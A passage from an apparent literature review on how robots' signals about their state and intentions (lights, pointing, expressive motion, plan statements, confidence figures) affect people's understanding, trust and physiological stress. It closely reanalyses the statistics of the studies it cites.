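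The experiment was also an uneven comparison of commands with openness about the robot's state. "Let's rotate the table clockwise" is a request, but it also displays intent by announcing HERB's chosen direction. The original statement leaves the listener as unsure of HERB's next move as before. The result is therefore better evidence about specific versus vague messages than about whether robots should share their reasoning. Switching direction also measures persuasion. A person who obeys a command may know what HERB is trying to do without understanding why, and would be just as likely to obey if HERB were wrong.

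When these participants disagreed with HERB, they only had to click once and watch a short clip. With a real table, they would have felt HERB pulling the other way and might have trapped their fingers. That could make people give in sooner, or make them angrier with a robot that claimed to know best.

### Recognising what a signal means

HERB's partners had no trouble understanding the words it used, but lights and gestures are more ambiguous.

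In *It's your turn!* (Krenn, Reinboth and colleagues, 2021), people wore virtual-reality headsets and stood across a conveyor belt from a life-sized robot in a virtual rubber-duck factory. The robot packed two or three parcels into a cardboard box and then stopped with the next one still on the belt. The experimenters had told participants only to watch and to help if needed. To succeed, participants had to pick up the parcel within a minute and put it in the box within another minute.

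One group saw the robot stop with its gripper above the parcel and give no other signal. A second saw the robot's arm point at the person and then at the parcel. A third saw blue arrows of light running down the gripper, and a fourth saw both the pointing and the arrows. Each round produced usable recordings of 124 people.

| Signal | Took over at once, round 1 | Succeeded in time, round 1 | Took over at once, round 2 | Succeeded in time, round 2 |
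|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 34 | 31 of 34 | 28 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Pointing | 7 of 33 | 31 of 33 | 28 of 33 | 33 of 33 |
| Light | 4 of 22 | 20 of 22 | 18 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Pointing and light | 12 of 35 | 30 of 35 | 22 of 34 | 31 of 34 |

The combined signal had mixed results. In the first round, 34% of the people who saw it took over at once, compared with 19% of everyone else, but their eventual success rate was slightly lower. Krenn and colleagues suggest that the combination helped people who understood it immediately and confused those who were already in doubt. All three failures in the second round were in this group. An exact test of those failures gives a *p* of about .02, but the comparison was chosen after seeing that this group did worst. The study was qualitative and reports no significance tests, so the evidence that two signals are worse than one is weak.

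The light by itself is a clearer example of a signal being misread. Among people who hadn't taken over at once in the first round, 15 of the 16 who saw only the light tried to give the parcel to the robot, compared with 13 of the 25 who saw no signal. Those who saw the light apparently recognised that the arrows were about the parcel and the gripper, but took them as a request to hand the parcel over, when the light was meant to tell them it was their turn.

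Pointing reduced some of the behaviour that suggests guessing. Without a signal, 10 of the 25 people looked around for one, 11 gestured to the robot to carry on, and 9 watched it and waited. Of the 24 who saw the arm point, nobody looked around for a signal or waved the robot on, and only one waited. But 94% of the pointing group succeeded in the first round, hardly more than the 91% of those with no signal.

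By the second round, 80% of the people given no signal took over at once because they had learned what it meant when the robot stopped. This fits the theoretical prediction that signals of a robot's momentary state help most before people have learned its habits.

Recognition is also the main result of *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (Bector, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026), which describes a way for a robot arm to show doubt about what it perceives through its movement. The method splits the velocity of the gripper, **v**, into a part along the line to its target and a part at right angles to that line:

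**v** = **v**∥ + **v**⊥

The robot shows how committed it is by approaching, pausing or retreating along the line. Sideways movement lets the camera see the target from another angle, so it shows that the robot is still gathering information. To express confidence, the arm approaches quickly with one short stop. To express curiosity, it looks from side to side as it approaches. To express hesitation, it pauses five times and backs away three times by 5 centimetres. To express fear, it retreats once, abruptly, and shivers.

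In an online survey, 55 people watched animations of all four movements side by side and chose a label for each.

| Intended state | Chose the intended label | Most common wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 47 (85%) | not reported |
| Curious | 29 (53%) | Hesitant, 13 |
| Hesitant | 34 (62%) | Fearful, 14 |
| Fearful | 38 (69%) | not reported |

People chose the intended label most often for every movement, but they could work out some answers by elimination because they saw the four movements together and the options included all four correct labels. Their own descriptions, which they wrote before seeing the options, are stronger evidence. The most common words were "confident", "curious", "confused" and "scared". Only the word for the hesitant movement, "confused", differed from the intended label, and it is arguably a better description of a robot with conflicting information.

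People also compared pairs of animations that differed in one detail. Thirteen of the 20 changes significantly affected how intense the state seemed. For example, 54 people thought an arm that retreated five times was more hesitant than one that retreated once, and one person thought the opposite. Changing the size of the shiver made no clear difference, perhaps because such a small movement is hard to see on a screen.

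The viewers didn't have to predict what the arm would do next, and the survey didn't measure trust. Mislabeling the arm's state could lead someone to mispredict its movement. An arm showing curiosity keeps approaching, but one showing hesitation may back away, so if the builder confused the first with the second, as 13 of the 55 viewers did, she might reach for the bridge just as the arm arrived. Bector and colleagues acknowledge that animations lack the scale, closeness and danger of a real arm. A sudden retreat that looks fearful on a screen could frighten someone whose elbow is behind the arm.

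### Predicting the goal from a few statements

Persiani and Hellström (2025) measured prediction directly in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, work they first presented at a conference in 2022. They argue that a robot asked about its plan shouldn't necessarily describe the steps in order, because the early steps are often the same whatever its goal.

Suppose a robot might have any of three goals, and its listener thinks them equally likely, so her uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If it says that it will go to the central corridor, and every plan starts there, she learns nothing. If it mentions a step that belongs to two of the three plans, she can rule out one goal, and her uncertainty falls to 1 bit. If it mentions a step that only one plan contains, she knows the goal. The method looks for the most informative set of steps, *o*, by comparing how probable they are under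 the robot's actual plan, π, with how probable they are on average across the plans the listener considers possible:

information gained = log *P*(*o* | π) − log (average *P*(*o*))

Ten people tested the method on a screen. In each of 12 scenarios, a warehouse robot was going to pick up two objects and leave through one of three doors. The screen showed the robot's plan in writing, adding one step at a time, and after each step participants chose one of three possible goals or said that they didn't know. The steps appeared in plan order, in reverse order or with the most informative first.

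With the informative order, participants were right 85% of the time after seeing a fifth of the plan, or about two statements. They needed about half the plan to do as well with reverse order, and almost all of it with plan order. They reached a correct answer significantly earlier with the informative order than with plan order (*p* = .001) or reverse order (*p* = .04). The informative order usually started with the objects the robot would collect and the door it would leave by. Plan order might start with going to the corridor, reaching the warehouse doors and entering a warehouse, which fit several possible goals.

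This could save a speaking robot a lot of time, because the plans averaged nine steps and it would say only two short sentences. But the experiment tested whether people could predict the robot's goal, and someone in a shared workspace often needs to know its next movement. A person standing in the central corridor would want to hear that the robot was coming there, even if this gave them little idea of which object it was going to fetch. The builder could use "I'm fetching the long bridge" to plan the tower, but "I'm about to swing left" would be more useful for keeping her hand out of the way. The participants were not physically in the scene, and Persiani and Hellström did not measure whether better predictions made them trust the robot more.

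### Trusting a robot that explains itself

People have more reason to use a robot's explanations when the robot makes mistakes. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) tested this with a simulated scout robot and 140 online participants. The robot searched a town ahead of its human partner and reported whether each building was safe. The partner chose whether to put on protective gear, which took time. A partner who entered a dangerous building without it died in the game, and the team had to restart the search.

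For some participants, the scout was always right. For others, it had a faulty camera that could miss gunmen, which made about one recommendation in six wrong. The scout gave its recommendation either alone, with a confidence figure such as 78%, or with what its camera, microphone and chemical sensor had detected. Unlike the confidence figures of the robot arm at the packing station, the scout's came from the same calculations as its recommendations, so they tended to be lower when its sensors disagreed.

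With the perfect scout, explanations made no significant difference to anything the researchers measured. With the weak one, they made a large difference.

| Average result with the weak scout | Confidence | Sensor readings | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability, out of 7 | 6.15 | 6.07 | 4.31 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 5.51 | 5.71 | 3.66 |
| Recommendations followed | 84.6% | 81.5% | 74.2% |
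| Correct decisions | 91.9% | 87.0% | 71.9% |
| Missions completed | 97.1% | 93.7% | 52.2% |

People with and without explanations did not differ significantly in the share of recommendations they followed, but they must have differed in which ones they followed. Someone who followed the weak scout's recommendation every time would have been right in about 83% of buildings. People with explanations did better than that, and people without them did worse.

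It is possible to estimate how well each group told good advice from bad. Let *f* be the share of correct recommendations that people followed and *g* the share of wrong ones. If one recommendation in six was wrong, then

share followed = (5/6)*f* + (1/6)*g*

share of correct decisions = (5/6)*f* + (1/6)(1 − *g*)

Solving these equations with the averages in the table gives the following estimates.

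| Weak scout's message | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| With confidence | 96% | 28% |
| With sensor readings | 91% | 34% |
| Recommendation only | 78% | 57% |

A later paper on the same data gives the weak scout's accuracy as 80%, which would change these estimates by less than four points. The explanations seem to have helped people accept more good advice and reject more bad advice, as trust calibration requires. This is some of the strongest evidence that knowing how sure a robot is, or what it has perceived, can improve decisions. But participants could read each message at a computer before acting, which the builder often can't do.

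People who received explanations from the weak scout rejected most of its wrong advice, though they trusted it about as much as others trusted the perfect scout without explanations (6.39). The trust ratings alone could have led to the opposite conclusion, that people trusted a faulty machine too much. They may have meant by their ratings that the scout's messages were useful, or that it showed its limits. A scout that is wrong one time in six, and shows when it is likely to be wrong, deserves more trust than one that gives no warning.

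Self-rated understanding is a less reliable measure. People who saw only confidence figures felt that they understood how the weak scout made decisions, although a figure such as 78% gives no information about how the scout reached a decision. They could have learned to be careful whenever the figure was low, but they could not have found out that the camera was at fault. People who saw the sensor readings might have noticed that the camera detected nothing in a building where the microphone picked up hostile voices. Wang and colleagues did not test whether anyone worked this out.

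A later set of missions, with 45 buildings, included a scout that learned from its mistakes (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023, *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*). For some people, the scout explained its recommendation and also said that an earlier one had been wrong and that it had adjusted its calculations. These people followed the scout more often and made more correct decisions than people whose scout gave only the reasons for its recommendation, or no reasons. When a robot is unreliable, admitting a mistake and saying what will change may therefore be more useful than explaining each recommendation.

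Gurney and colleagues also found that people who made more correct choices rated the scout as more benevolent, even after the researchers accounted for the type of scout and how often people had followed it. Each additional correct choice was associated with a rating about 0.13 points higher on a seven-point scale in the original data and 0.10 points higher in the later set. This is a reason to be careful with trust ratings, because the scout's readings and recommendations followed a script, so people with the same version differed in their results only because of their own choices.

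This is a correlation, and people who understood the scout better may have both made better choices and liked it more. The pattern was also weaker for ratings of the scout's ability, the kind of trust that explanations had raised in the earlier analysis. Still, explanations helped people succeed, and people who succeed may give the robot some of the credit for their own decisions. Experimenters could reduce this problem at the block table by asking the builder to rate the arm after she reads its display but before she finds out whether it brought the right piece.

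## Experiments that measured stress and discomfort

Evidence about stress has to come mainly from people sitting within reach of a real robot arm, because a simulated robot can't hit them. Researchers have recorded people's heartbeats and sweating while changing how the arm moved, and have learned a fair amount about what makes people uneasy. Very few studies have changed what the robot displayed, and their results conflict.

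### What heart and skin measurements respond to

The sympathetic branch of the nervous system prepares the body for action, and the parasympathetic branch calms it. Under stress, the heart usually beats faster and more evenly. Researchers therefore measure both heart rate and heart-rate variability, the small differences in the time between heartbeats. A common measure of variability, RMSSD, is the square root of the average squared difference between one interval and the next.

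Suppose successive gaps between the builder's heartbeats last 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds while she rests. The changes are 50, −60 and 50, so

RMSSD = √((50² + 60² + 50²)/3) ≈ 54 ms.

If the gaps between her heartbeats last 700, 710, 695 and 705 milliseconds while the arm swings past her, RMSSD falls to about 12 milliseconds. The drop shows that her body is more aroused, but it doesn't show the cause. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026) interprets a lower RMSSD as a sign of stress, anger, anxiety or fear.

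Skin conductance rises when the sweat glands become more active, especially on the palms and soles. Its slow component reflects a person's general state, and its fast component responds to particular events. *Assessing Workers' Mental Stress in Hand-over Activities during Human-robot Collaboration* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) explains that the fast response fades within seconds. The fast component could therefore show how the builder reacted to one wrong delivery, whereas heart-rate variability usually needs a minute or more of recording.

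All these measures also respond to effort. *Exploring psychophysiological methods for human-robot collaboration in construction* (2025), a review, cites evidence that skin-conductance responses become more frequent as mental load increases. Physical work raises heart rate. If a display helps the builder place eight pieces a minute instead of six, her heart may beat faster because she is working harder, even if she feels calmer.

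Movement can also distort the signal itself. Biton, Cohen and Shoval (*Feedback modalities in human-cobot collaboration*, 2026) chose heart-rate variability over skin conductance because hand movements and changes in pressure disturb skin electrodes. Su, Jung and colleagues (*Exploring the impact of human-robot interaction on workers' mental stress*, 2024) put the electrodes on the sole of the foot instead. They also preferred heart rate to heart-rate variability, which they considered more vulnerable to movement.

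The effect of a robot's novelty on stress is hard to remove from an experiment. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives* (2025) cites findings that people are more stressed when they first approach and program a robot than they are later. If participants always work without the display first and with it second, the display may therefore seem to reduce stress when they have only become used to the robot.

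Researchers usually subtract a resting measurement from each person's results, which removes differences between people but not the effects of effort. Comparing stretches of the same activity controls for effort better. For example, the walking-guidance researchers compared only the stretches in which people walked with the robot, leaving out the turns and interviews.

Even careful measurements may not match what people feel. In *Beyond Task Performance* (2025), people worked with a robot at four levels of automation in a simulated wood workshop. The correlations between their heart-rate variability and their experience were inconclusive.

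### How an unpredictable path changes a reach

The best-known evidence that uncertainty causes discomfort comes from people's movements. In *Robot Movement Uncertainty Determines Human Discomfort in Co-worker Scenarios* (Héraïz-Bekkis, Ganesh and colleagues, 2020), 21 people slid a stylus from a starting point to a line on a table, in time with beeps one second apart. A robot arm holding a padded stick swept back and forth beside them. Participants could aim for any point on the line, so they could bend their reach away from the robot.

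Héraïz-Bekkis and colleagues compared four models of discomfort. Each is based on a different feature of the robot's earlier sweeps:

- how close the robot came, on average, to the person's undisturbed path
- how fast it moved on average
- how wide a range it covered
- how much its nearest approach varied from sweep to sweep

The fourth is the uncertainty model:

discomfort = γ × standard deviation of the nearest approach

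Here γ is an unknown scaling constant, so the model predicts which pattern should cause more discomfort but not how much. The researchers then designed three movement patterns for which the models make different predictions. Each person experienced all three in a balanced order, with 100 reaches per pattern.

| Robot's sweeps | Average nearest approach | Standard deviation | Extra sideways bend in the reach |
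|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 mm | 0 mm | 41 mm |
| Somewhat varied | 13 mm | 11.5 mm | 53 mm |
| More varied | 26 mm | 23 mm | 60 mm |

The first two models predict the most discomfort with identical sweeps, because the robot then came closest and moved fastest on average. The range model predicts no difference, because the robot stayed within the same 140 millimetres throughout. Only the uncertainty model predicts the order the researchers observed in the 18 people they analysed. The pattern had a significant effect (*p* = .020), and the most varied sweeps differed significantly from the identical ones (*p* = .04).

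The uncertainty model ranks the patterns well but poorly predicts how far people bent their reach. With identical sweeps, the standard deviation is zero, so the model predicts no discomfort, yet people still bent their reach by 41 millimetres. Uncertainty added about 18 millimetres. It explains the differences between the patterns, but most of the bend must have come from something else, such as having a robot nearby.

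The bend also may not measure discomfort. It correlated only weakly with people's ratings of anxiety (*r* = 0.24), sharing about 6% of their variation. The anxiety ratings did not differ significantly between the patterns, and recordings of muscle activity and pulse showed no consistent trend. Even a calm person might leave more room as a precaution when she can't predict the robot's next sweep.

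Héraïz-Bekkis and colleagues emphasize that perceived uncertainty is what matters, and suggest that even a regular robot might cause discomfort in a dark room or behind someone's back. A line on the table showing how far the next sweep will reach might therefore remove some of the extra 18 millimetres. The researchers did not test any display, so their result supports the link from uncertainty to discomfort but does not show whether displaying the robot's plan would reduce that discomfort.

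### Pauses, speed and control

The builder's main problem is the robot arm's unexplained pauses, and Lu and colleagues tested such a pause directly. Eight people took drink bottles from an arm and sorted them by flavour. In some rounds the arm moved straight to the person. In others it paused for two seconds halfway along the same path, or pulled back towards its base before delivering the bottle.

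Skin conductance, measured as a share of each person's highest average, was 0.65 with the sudden stop and 0.49 when the arm pulled back first (*p* = .028). People also reported more frustration with the stop. Lu and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid sudden, unpredictable stops. But the two movements also followed different paths, so the fairer comparison is between the direct path with and without the stop, where the difference was not significant. With only eight people, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

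Speed had a clearer effect, with averages of 0.67 at one metre per second and 0.48 at half that speed. Skin conductance was also higher when the arm approached from the side, where people could see only part of its movement, than from the front. This fits the idea that people become tense when they can't follow what the robot is doing. Workload ratings did not differ between the two directions, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown this effect.

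Giving people control over the robot may calm them even without a display. In Su and colleagues' experiment, 24 people attached small Lego pieces to large blocks that an arm delivered. In some sessions, the arm brought a block every 16 seconds and opened its gripper two seconds after arriving. In others, participants pressed a button, made a hand gesture or spoke to tell the arm when to open its gripper, and sometimes when to fetch the next block.

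Workload ratings, skin conductance, neck-muscle activity and heart rate were significantly lower when people could give commands. The two-second delay before the gripper opened was predictable either way, so people probably benefited more from setting the pace than from having less to guess. They showed more stress when they had to give two commands per block than when they gave one, so more control was not always better. Giving commands by gesture was more stressful than using buttons or speech.

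*Does it Feel Safer?* (Renz, Dargahi Nobari and colleagues, 2024), a pilot study at TU Dortmund, varied how a robot arm avoided collisions. Twenty male students assembled wooden toys while the arm worked at a separate table, placed parts in front of them or put parts in their hands. When the arm delivered parts, it used one of three control strategies. Under the default, it stopped only after a collision. Under the second, it planned around the person's current position, and under the third, it predicted where the person would move over the next 0.4 seconds.

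"Stress" in this study means the NASA-TLX workload score. The researchers also recorded heart rate and skin conductance, but used them as inputs to software that predicted the scores. Scores were 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations higher when the arm delivered parts than when it worked at a separate table. This difference was highly statistically significant, but the analysis overstated its certainty because it counted each person's score from the separate-table session three times, once for each control strategy.

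The effect of the control strategy was borderline (*p* = .050). Planning around the person's current position lowered scores compared with the default (*p* = .029), but planning around their predicted movement did not (*p* = .38). Renz and colleagues suggest that people found it unintuitive when the arm avoided places they had not yet moved to. If so, improving a robot's predictions of a person's movement can make the robot harder for that person to predict, and displaying those predictions might help. However, scores did not differ significantly between the two avoidance strategies, and the robot displayed no information.

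### Experiments that changed the display

Hagiwara, Ikeura and colleagues (2003), in *Previous Notice Method of Robotic Arm Motion for Suppressing Threat to Human*, attached lights to the tip of a robot arm and lit them as a warning before the arm moved. Judging by people's ratings of how threatening the arm seemed, a warning of 1.0 to 1.5 seconds worked best. The ratings don't show whether the warning reduced physiological stress.

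*Mental stress and safety awareness during human-robot collaboration* (2022), a review by Lu, Xie and colleagues, describes a 2010 experiment by Arai, Kato and Fujita that varied a robot arm's distance, its speed and whether people had advance notice of its movement. Bodily measures and questionnaires both showed more stress when the arm came close or moved fast. Arai's team recommended notifying people before the robot moves, though this is weaker evidence than a measured drop in stress.

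An earlier experiment from the same laboratory suggests that extra information can be stressful. In *Assessment of Mental Stress on Human Operators Induced by the Assembly Support*, Kato and Arai (2009) found that adding a voice and an optical pointer to written instructions increased bodily signs of both mental and emotional stress. The additions told people how to do the assembly rather than what the robot was about to do, but a display of the robot's state would also take up their attention.

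In *HARMONI* (2025), 20 people steered a distant robot with and without guiding forces on their hand. With guidance, 13 of them had a lower heart rate, and the average drop was 1.05%, which is less than one beat per minute at a heart rate of 80. The researchers interpret this as reduced stress, but if guidance had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7 would still occur about one time in four. The participants were also out of the robot's reach, unlike people who share its workspace.

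#### Showing which step the robot is in

The result that most favours the claim comes from an experiment that displayed the robot's current step. In *Pick the Right Co-Worker* (Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues, 2022), 14 people assembled aluminium profiles in three ten-minute sessions, in random order. In one session, a human assistant handed them parts. In another, a robot arm did so without giving any feedback. In the third, a monitor showed whether the arm was, for example, reaching for a part, grasping it or handing it over.

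People had smaller fast skin-conductance responses when a monitor showed the robot's state than when the robot gave no feedback, both among the eight newcomers to robots and the six people with experience. A heart-rate measure of mental effort was also lower in both groups. The median workload score was 40 with the monitor, 53 without it and 57 with the human assistant. People also spent less time looking at the robot with the monitor, which suggests they felt less need to check on it.

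The two robots differed in more than the monitor. The robot without feedback required people to authorise every movement by pressing buttons on a tablet. The robot with feedback started by itself when people moved to the next page of the instructions, and the experimenters demonstrated how to pause it or correct its mistakes. Su and colleagues' results suggest that giving fewer commands can lower stress on its own, so the monitor may account for little of the improvement.

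The statistics also make the results look more certain than they are. Lagomarsino and colleagues divided each session into four blocks of two and a half minutes. They report some *p*-values below .001 for the six experienced people, but with one pair of values per person, a paired Wilcoxon test on six people cannot give a *p*-value below 2/2⁶, or about .03. They must have counted the blocks as separate observations, although four blocks from one person are much less informative than one block from each of four people.

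#### Signals for turn-taking and joint movement

Biton and colleagues varied the signals a robot gave to 79 students and measured the students' heart-rate variability. Their sample was much larger than Lagomarsino and colleagues' 14. In the first task, each student and a robot arm took turns adding blocks to a tower. The arm gave no signal, said that it was the student's turn, showed this on a screen or did both. The signals are simple stage displays because they show that the robot has finished and is waiting.

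In the second task, the student and the arm pulled strings to guide a ball along a path. A voice or arrows on a screen indicated which way the student should pull. In another version, a projected assistive interface marked the ball's next target with a red circle.

The stress index in the table combines features of the heartbeat, and a higher value suggests more stress. The table gives limits for values that Biton and colleagues describe only in relation to others.

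| Task and signal | Average time | Felt comfortable | Stress index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower, none | 2.33 min | 53% | 11.92 |
| Tower, voice | 2.62 min | 60% | below 11.92 |
| Tower, screen | 2.87 min | 46% | 9.85 |
| Tower, voice and screen | 3.05 min | 65% | 10.18 |
| Ball, none | 2.05 min | 33% | between 10.42 and 12.10 |
| Ball, voice | 1.85 min | 53% | 10.47 |
| Ball, screen arrows | 1.70 min | 43% | 10.42 |
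| Ball, voice and arrows | 1.57 min | 58% | 10.72 |
| Ball, target circle | 1.23 min | 77% | 12.10 |

In the tower task, the index was highest without a signal, as advocates of displays would expect, but none of the bodily measures differed significantly between the versions. The signals also slowed the work. Students could see when the arm had placed its block, so there was little uncertainty for the signals to remove. The result is weaker evidence about a robot whose pauses are hard to interpret.

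In the ball task, the index was significantly lower with the arrows than with no signal (*p* = .039). This is the clearest evidence here that a display can reduce a physical sign of stress. But the arrows were instructions for the students and did not show what the robot had inferred or chosen. The researchers also tested about nine heart measures, so one or two results just below .05 could easily be due to chance.

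The comfort questionnaire and the stress index, which came from a heart monitor, gave nearly opposite results. Students liked the target circle best and finished fastest with it, but their stress index was also highest with it. In the tower task, the screen had the lowest stress index of those reported, and also the lowest comfort.

Biton and colleagues suggest that the higher index with the circle reflects engagement with the task. That is plausible, since students who finish in 74 seconds instead of 123 are working harder. The shorter recording could also have raised the index, because it left less time for extreme heartbeats and the index depends partly on the gap between the longest and shortest beats. But the researchers also suggest that the high index in the tower task without a signal may reflect uncertainty. If a high value means engagement when people like a display and uncertainty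 when they have none, no heart measurement could be evidence against the display. An independent measure of effort would help separate the two explanations.

Every student also experienced the signals in the same order. In the ball task, times fell steadily from the first version listed to the last. If the students tried the versions in that order, practice could explain much of the improvement. The reported statistics imply samples of 83 and 81 people, not 79.

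### Stress after robot errors

A display may matter most when something goes wrong. The same three researchers tested this in *Analysing Stress and Perceived Safety in Human-Cobot Collaboration*. They gave 80 students the same two tasks but added deliberate errors in random order. The similar samples and tasks suggest that the two papers share many participants, so they may not provide independent evidence about the displays.

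| Error | What happened | Reported bodily response |
|---|---|---|
| Robot failure | The arm stopped and entered a fault state | Lasted beyond the failure |
| Communication error | Information about the robot's status was late, incomplete or contradictory | Moderate increase in stress |
| Motion error | The arm took a safe but unexpected path, such as putting a block in the wrong place | Largest increase in stress |

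Errors also significantly lowered trust. Robot failures mainly made the arm seem less reliable, while motion errors reduced people's sense of safety the most. These results are preliminary, and the paper doesn't report how large the responses were.

The long stress response to a robot failure is relevant to the builder beside a still arm. The researchers interpret it as a sign that trust recovered slowly, but a stress index doesn't measure trust, and they cite mixed evidence on whether stress and trust change together. People may have stayed tense because they didn't know whether the arm would start again. A display reading "stopped, safe to reach in" might shorten that tension, but the word "fault" alone might not.

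The paper also reports that transparent feedback using both sound and vision helped trust recover after errors. This finding comes closest to the full claim, but it is hard to assess without knowing how far trust fell with each kind of feedback, how soon the researchers measured it again and how much it recovered. The two tasks also make it hard to tell what information helped. The paper says the projected interface showed the robot's intentions and status, while the fuller report on the ball task describes it as a red circle marking the next target.

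According to active inference, stress should rise when a display is wrong, and the communication errors come close to testing this prediction. Stress did rise, but less than when the arm moved unexpectedly. Experimenters could measure how much of that rise the display caused by having the arm make the same movement with a correct message, a false message and no message, and comparing the fast skin-conductance response in the seconds that follow.

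## Observation outside the laboratory and reviews of the literature

People in an experiment know that they are there to deal with a robot, and the experimenter has often explained its signals. A builder at work may see the same light a hundred times a day while other machines run around her. Few researchers have studied these displays in such conditions. The nearest evidence comes from studies of people who encountered robots in public places, visits to factories, and reviews that compared large numbers of studies.

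### Getting people to notice

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, put a robot the size of a pavement delivery robot on a university campus for 15.5 hours. It drove up to a puddle with leaves in it and stopped, as if its camera couldn't interpret the reflections. Two lenses like those of binoculars then flipped open. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture with the confusing object coloured in, a description of the problem and a request for help. Two researchers staged the robot's uncertainty, using remote control to drive it, open the lenses and choose its written replies.

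The researchers hid the message behind lenses so that people would help out of curiosity rather than obligation. Passers-by helped 29 times, 12 times alone and 17 times in groups.

| Place | Passers-by per minute | Hours | Estimated passers-by | Occasions when someone helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement outside a faculty building | 7.3 | 6.5 | 2,850 | 14 |
| Main path from public transport | 28.2 | 5.5 | 9,310 | 10 |
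| Courtyard | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1,050 | 5 |

Multiplying the traffic counts by the hours gives an estimate of about one occasion for every 450 passers-by. This is rough because each count covers only 15 minutes of video and the robot was not stuck the whole time. Most people walked past without noticing the robot. Yu and colleagues added a waving flagpole, which drew hardly any more attention, and then a two-note beep, which made more people look up but did not significantly increase the number who did more than look.

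The builder has more reason to watch her robot arm than a student has to watch a delivery robot, because she needs the bridge the arm is holding. But the low numbers show how much laboratory results may depend on participants already watching the robot.

A light that people could see from a distance worked better. *Mobile Service Robot State Revealing through Expressive Lights* (Baraka and Veloso, 2018) reports an experiment with CoBot, a wheeled robot that carries objects and escorts visitors around a university building. CoBot can't press lift buttons, so it has to wait for someone to help. In the experiment, it stood by a lift with a written request for help on its screen. When a blue light on its body pulsed slowly, 17 of 30 people pressed the button, compared with 7 of 30 when the light was off (*p* = .007).

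Unlike the campus study, this one had a comparison group, so it is good evidence that the light changed what people did. The size of the change is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from these counts, is about 10 to 57 percentage points. The effect also varied between floors: one floor had seven helpers against one, and another had four against three. The observer could see whether the light was on while deciding whom to count. People taking the lift themselves were included only if they also pressed the button for the robot, which would have raised the rate of helping in both conditions.

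The experiment can't show that the light reduced guessing, because the screen displayed the request with or without it. The light may simply have made people look at the screen. Baraka and Veloso attribute the effect to both the light's meaning and its ability to attract attention. They would have needed a third condition, with an equally bright but meaningless light, to separate the two.

For more than a year, CoBot's lights had been running whenever the robot was in use. That was long enough for people to learn a signal or to stop noticing it, but the experiment recorded single encounters and did not measure how well each person knew the robot.

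### Working out what a signal means

Baraka and Veloso chose the lights by surveying 38 people with backgrounds in robotics, design or engineering. Participants knew what the robot was doing in each scene and picked the light that suited it best. They preferred a slow blue light for waiting, a flashing red one for a blocked path, and a bar that filled from the bottom for progress on a task. Red and green was the most popular colour pair for the bar, but in everyday use the red confused people who associated it with a blocked path, so the designers changed the background to dark blue. The survey could not reveal this clash because participants had considered each scene separately.

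People who already know what a light means can't show whether a stranger would understand it. Baraka and Veloso therefore showed nine videos of CoBot to 42 others, half of whom saw the robot with its lights on. For each video, viewers chose one of four explanations for what the robot was doing. They were right 76% of the time with the lights and 56% without them (*p* < .001). Some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. If everyone who didn't know the answer picked at random, the share who did know is

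(0.757 − 0.25)/0.75 ≈ 68% with the lights, and (0.561 − 0.25)/0.75 ≈ 41% without.

In one video, CoBot stood silent while it searched the web to answer someone's question, and the bar showed how far the search had got. This is a stage display in the middle of a decision, which few researchers have tested. The benefit of the lights did not differ significantly between the nine videos, but with 21 viewers in each group, the test could have missed considerable differences. Viewers explained what they had seen but didn't have to predict when the robot would move, and they had nothing else to attend to.

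Strangers on the campus found signals harder to understand. Twelve of the people who approached the robot said that the flag or the beep had made them stop, but nine of them had not understood the signal as a request for help. Yu and colleagues also interviewed 21 people who had noticed the robot and walked on. Nine of them didn't realise that it needed anything, and three were in a hurry. The other nine realised that it was probably stuck but left it alone, mostly because they thought it belonged to somebody else or that a professional should deal with it.

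Those last nine had guessed the robot's state correctly, but this did not change what they did, because they had no indication that they were allowed to step in. A factory worker may be in the same position if maintenance staff are responsible for the robot. The message "path blocked" is then less useful to her than "path blocked, please move the box".

People who looked through the lenses had little trouble. They typically glanced at the puddle, checked the path and told the robot that it was safe to go on. A few cleared the leaves away or pushed the robot forward. But the puddle was easy to identify, and Yu and colleagues didn't test a robot that stopped there without a message, so we can't tell from the study how much the message helped.

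### Trust after a short meeting

Yu and colleagues interviewed 24 people who had engaged with the robot. Ten said they trusted it more after seeing that it was unsure, six said this made little difference, and one trusted it less. The result is striking, given that a few wet leaves had stopped the robot. However, the interviewees belonged to the small minority who chose to approach it, and they had usually just watched it thank them and drive on.

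Several participants who trusted the robot more thought it was intelligent because it recognised its own doubt and asked for help. Five saw the request as part of its training, and one expected that it could "probably resolve it itself" next time. In fact, a researcher was restarting it with a gamepad. Some of the extra trust was therefore poorly calibrated, because it rested on abilities the robot did not have. A builder who believed that her robot arm learned from every correction might stop checking its deliveries after a day or two, even though it was making as many mistakes as before.

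Three people gave a sounder reason, that they could take part in the robot's decision. That would be a good reason to trust any robot that really stopped and waited for an answer.

The CoBot videos support a gain in trust less strongly than Baraka and Veloso suggest. Viewers who saw the lights did not report significantly more trust in CoBot or in robots generally. But they disagreed more strongly with a statement that they would trust robots less after watching the videos (4.3 against 3.5 out of 5, *p* = .008). Baraka and Veloso treat this as a larger increase in trust, but a person whose trust had not changed would also disagree with the statement.

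### People who work with cobots

Unlike a passer-by, a worker assigned to a confusing robot has to get used to it. Sauppé and Mutlu (2015), in *The Social Impact of a Robot Co-Worker in Industrial Settings*, studied three American factories that had owned Baxter, a two-armed robot, for four to eight months. Sauppé spent seven days on site watching the robots and the people around them, and the researchers interviewed 17 employees. Workers relied on cues from the robot to understand its actions, and the researchers observed that this understanding was critical to feeling safe near it.

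This is some of the best evidence that being able to read a robot still matters once the robot is no longer new. It is not evidence that adding a display would help, because all three factories had the same model of robot and the researchers could not compare it with one that gave fewer cues. Causation could also run the other way, if workers who already feel safe spend more time near the robot and so learn to read it.

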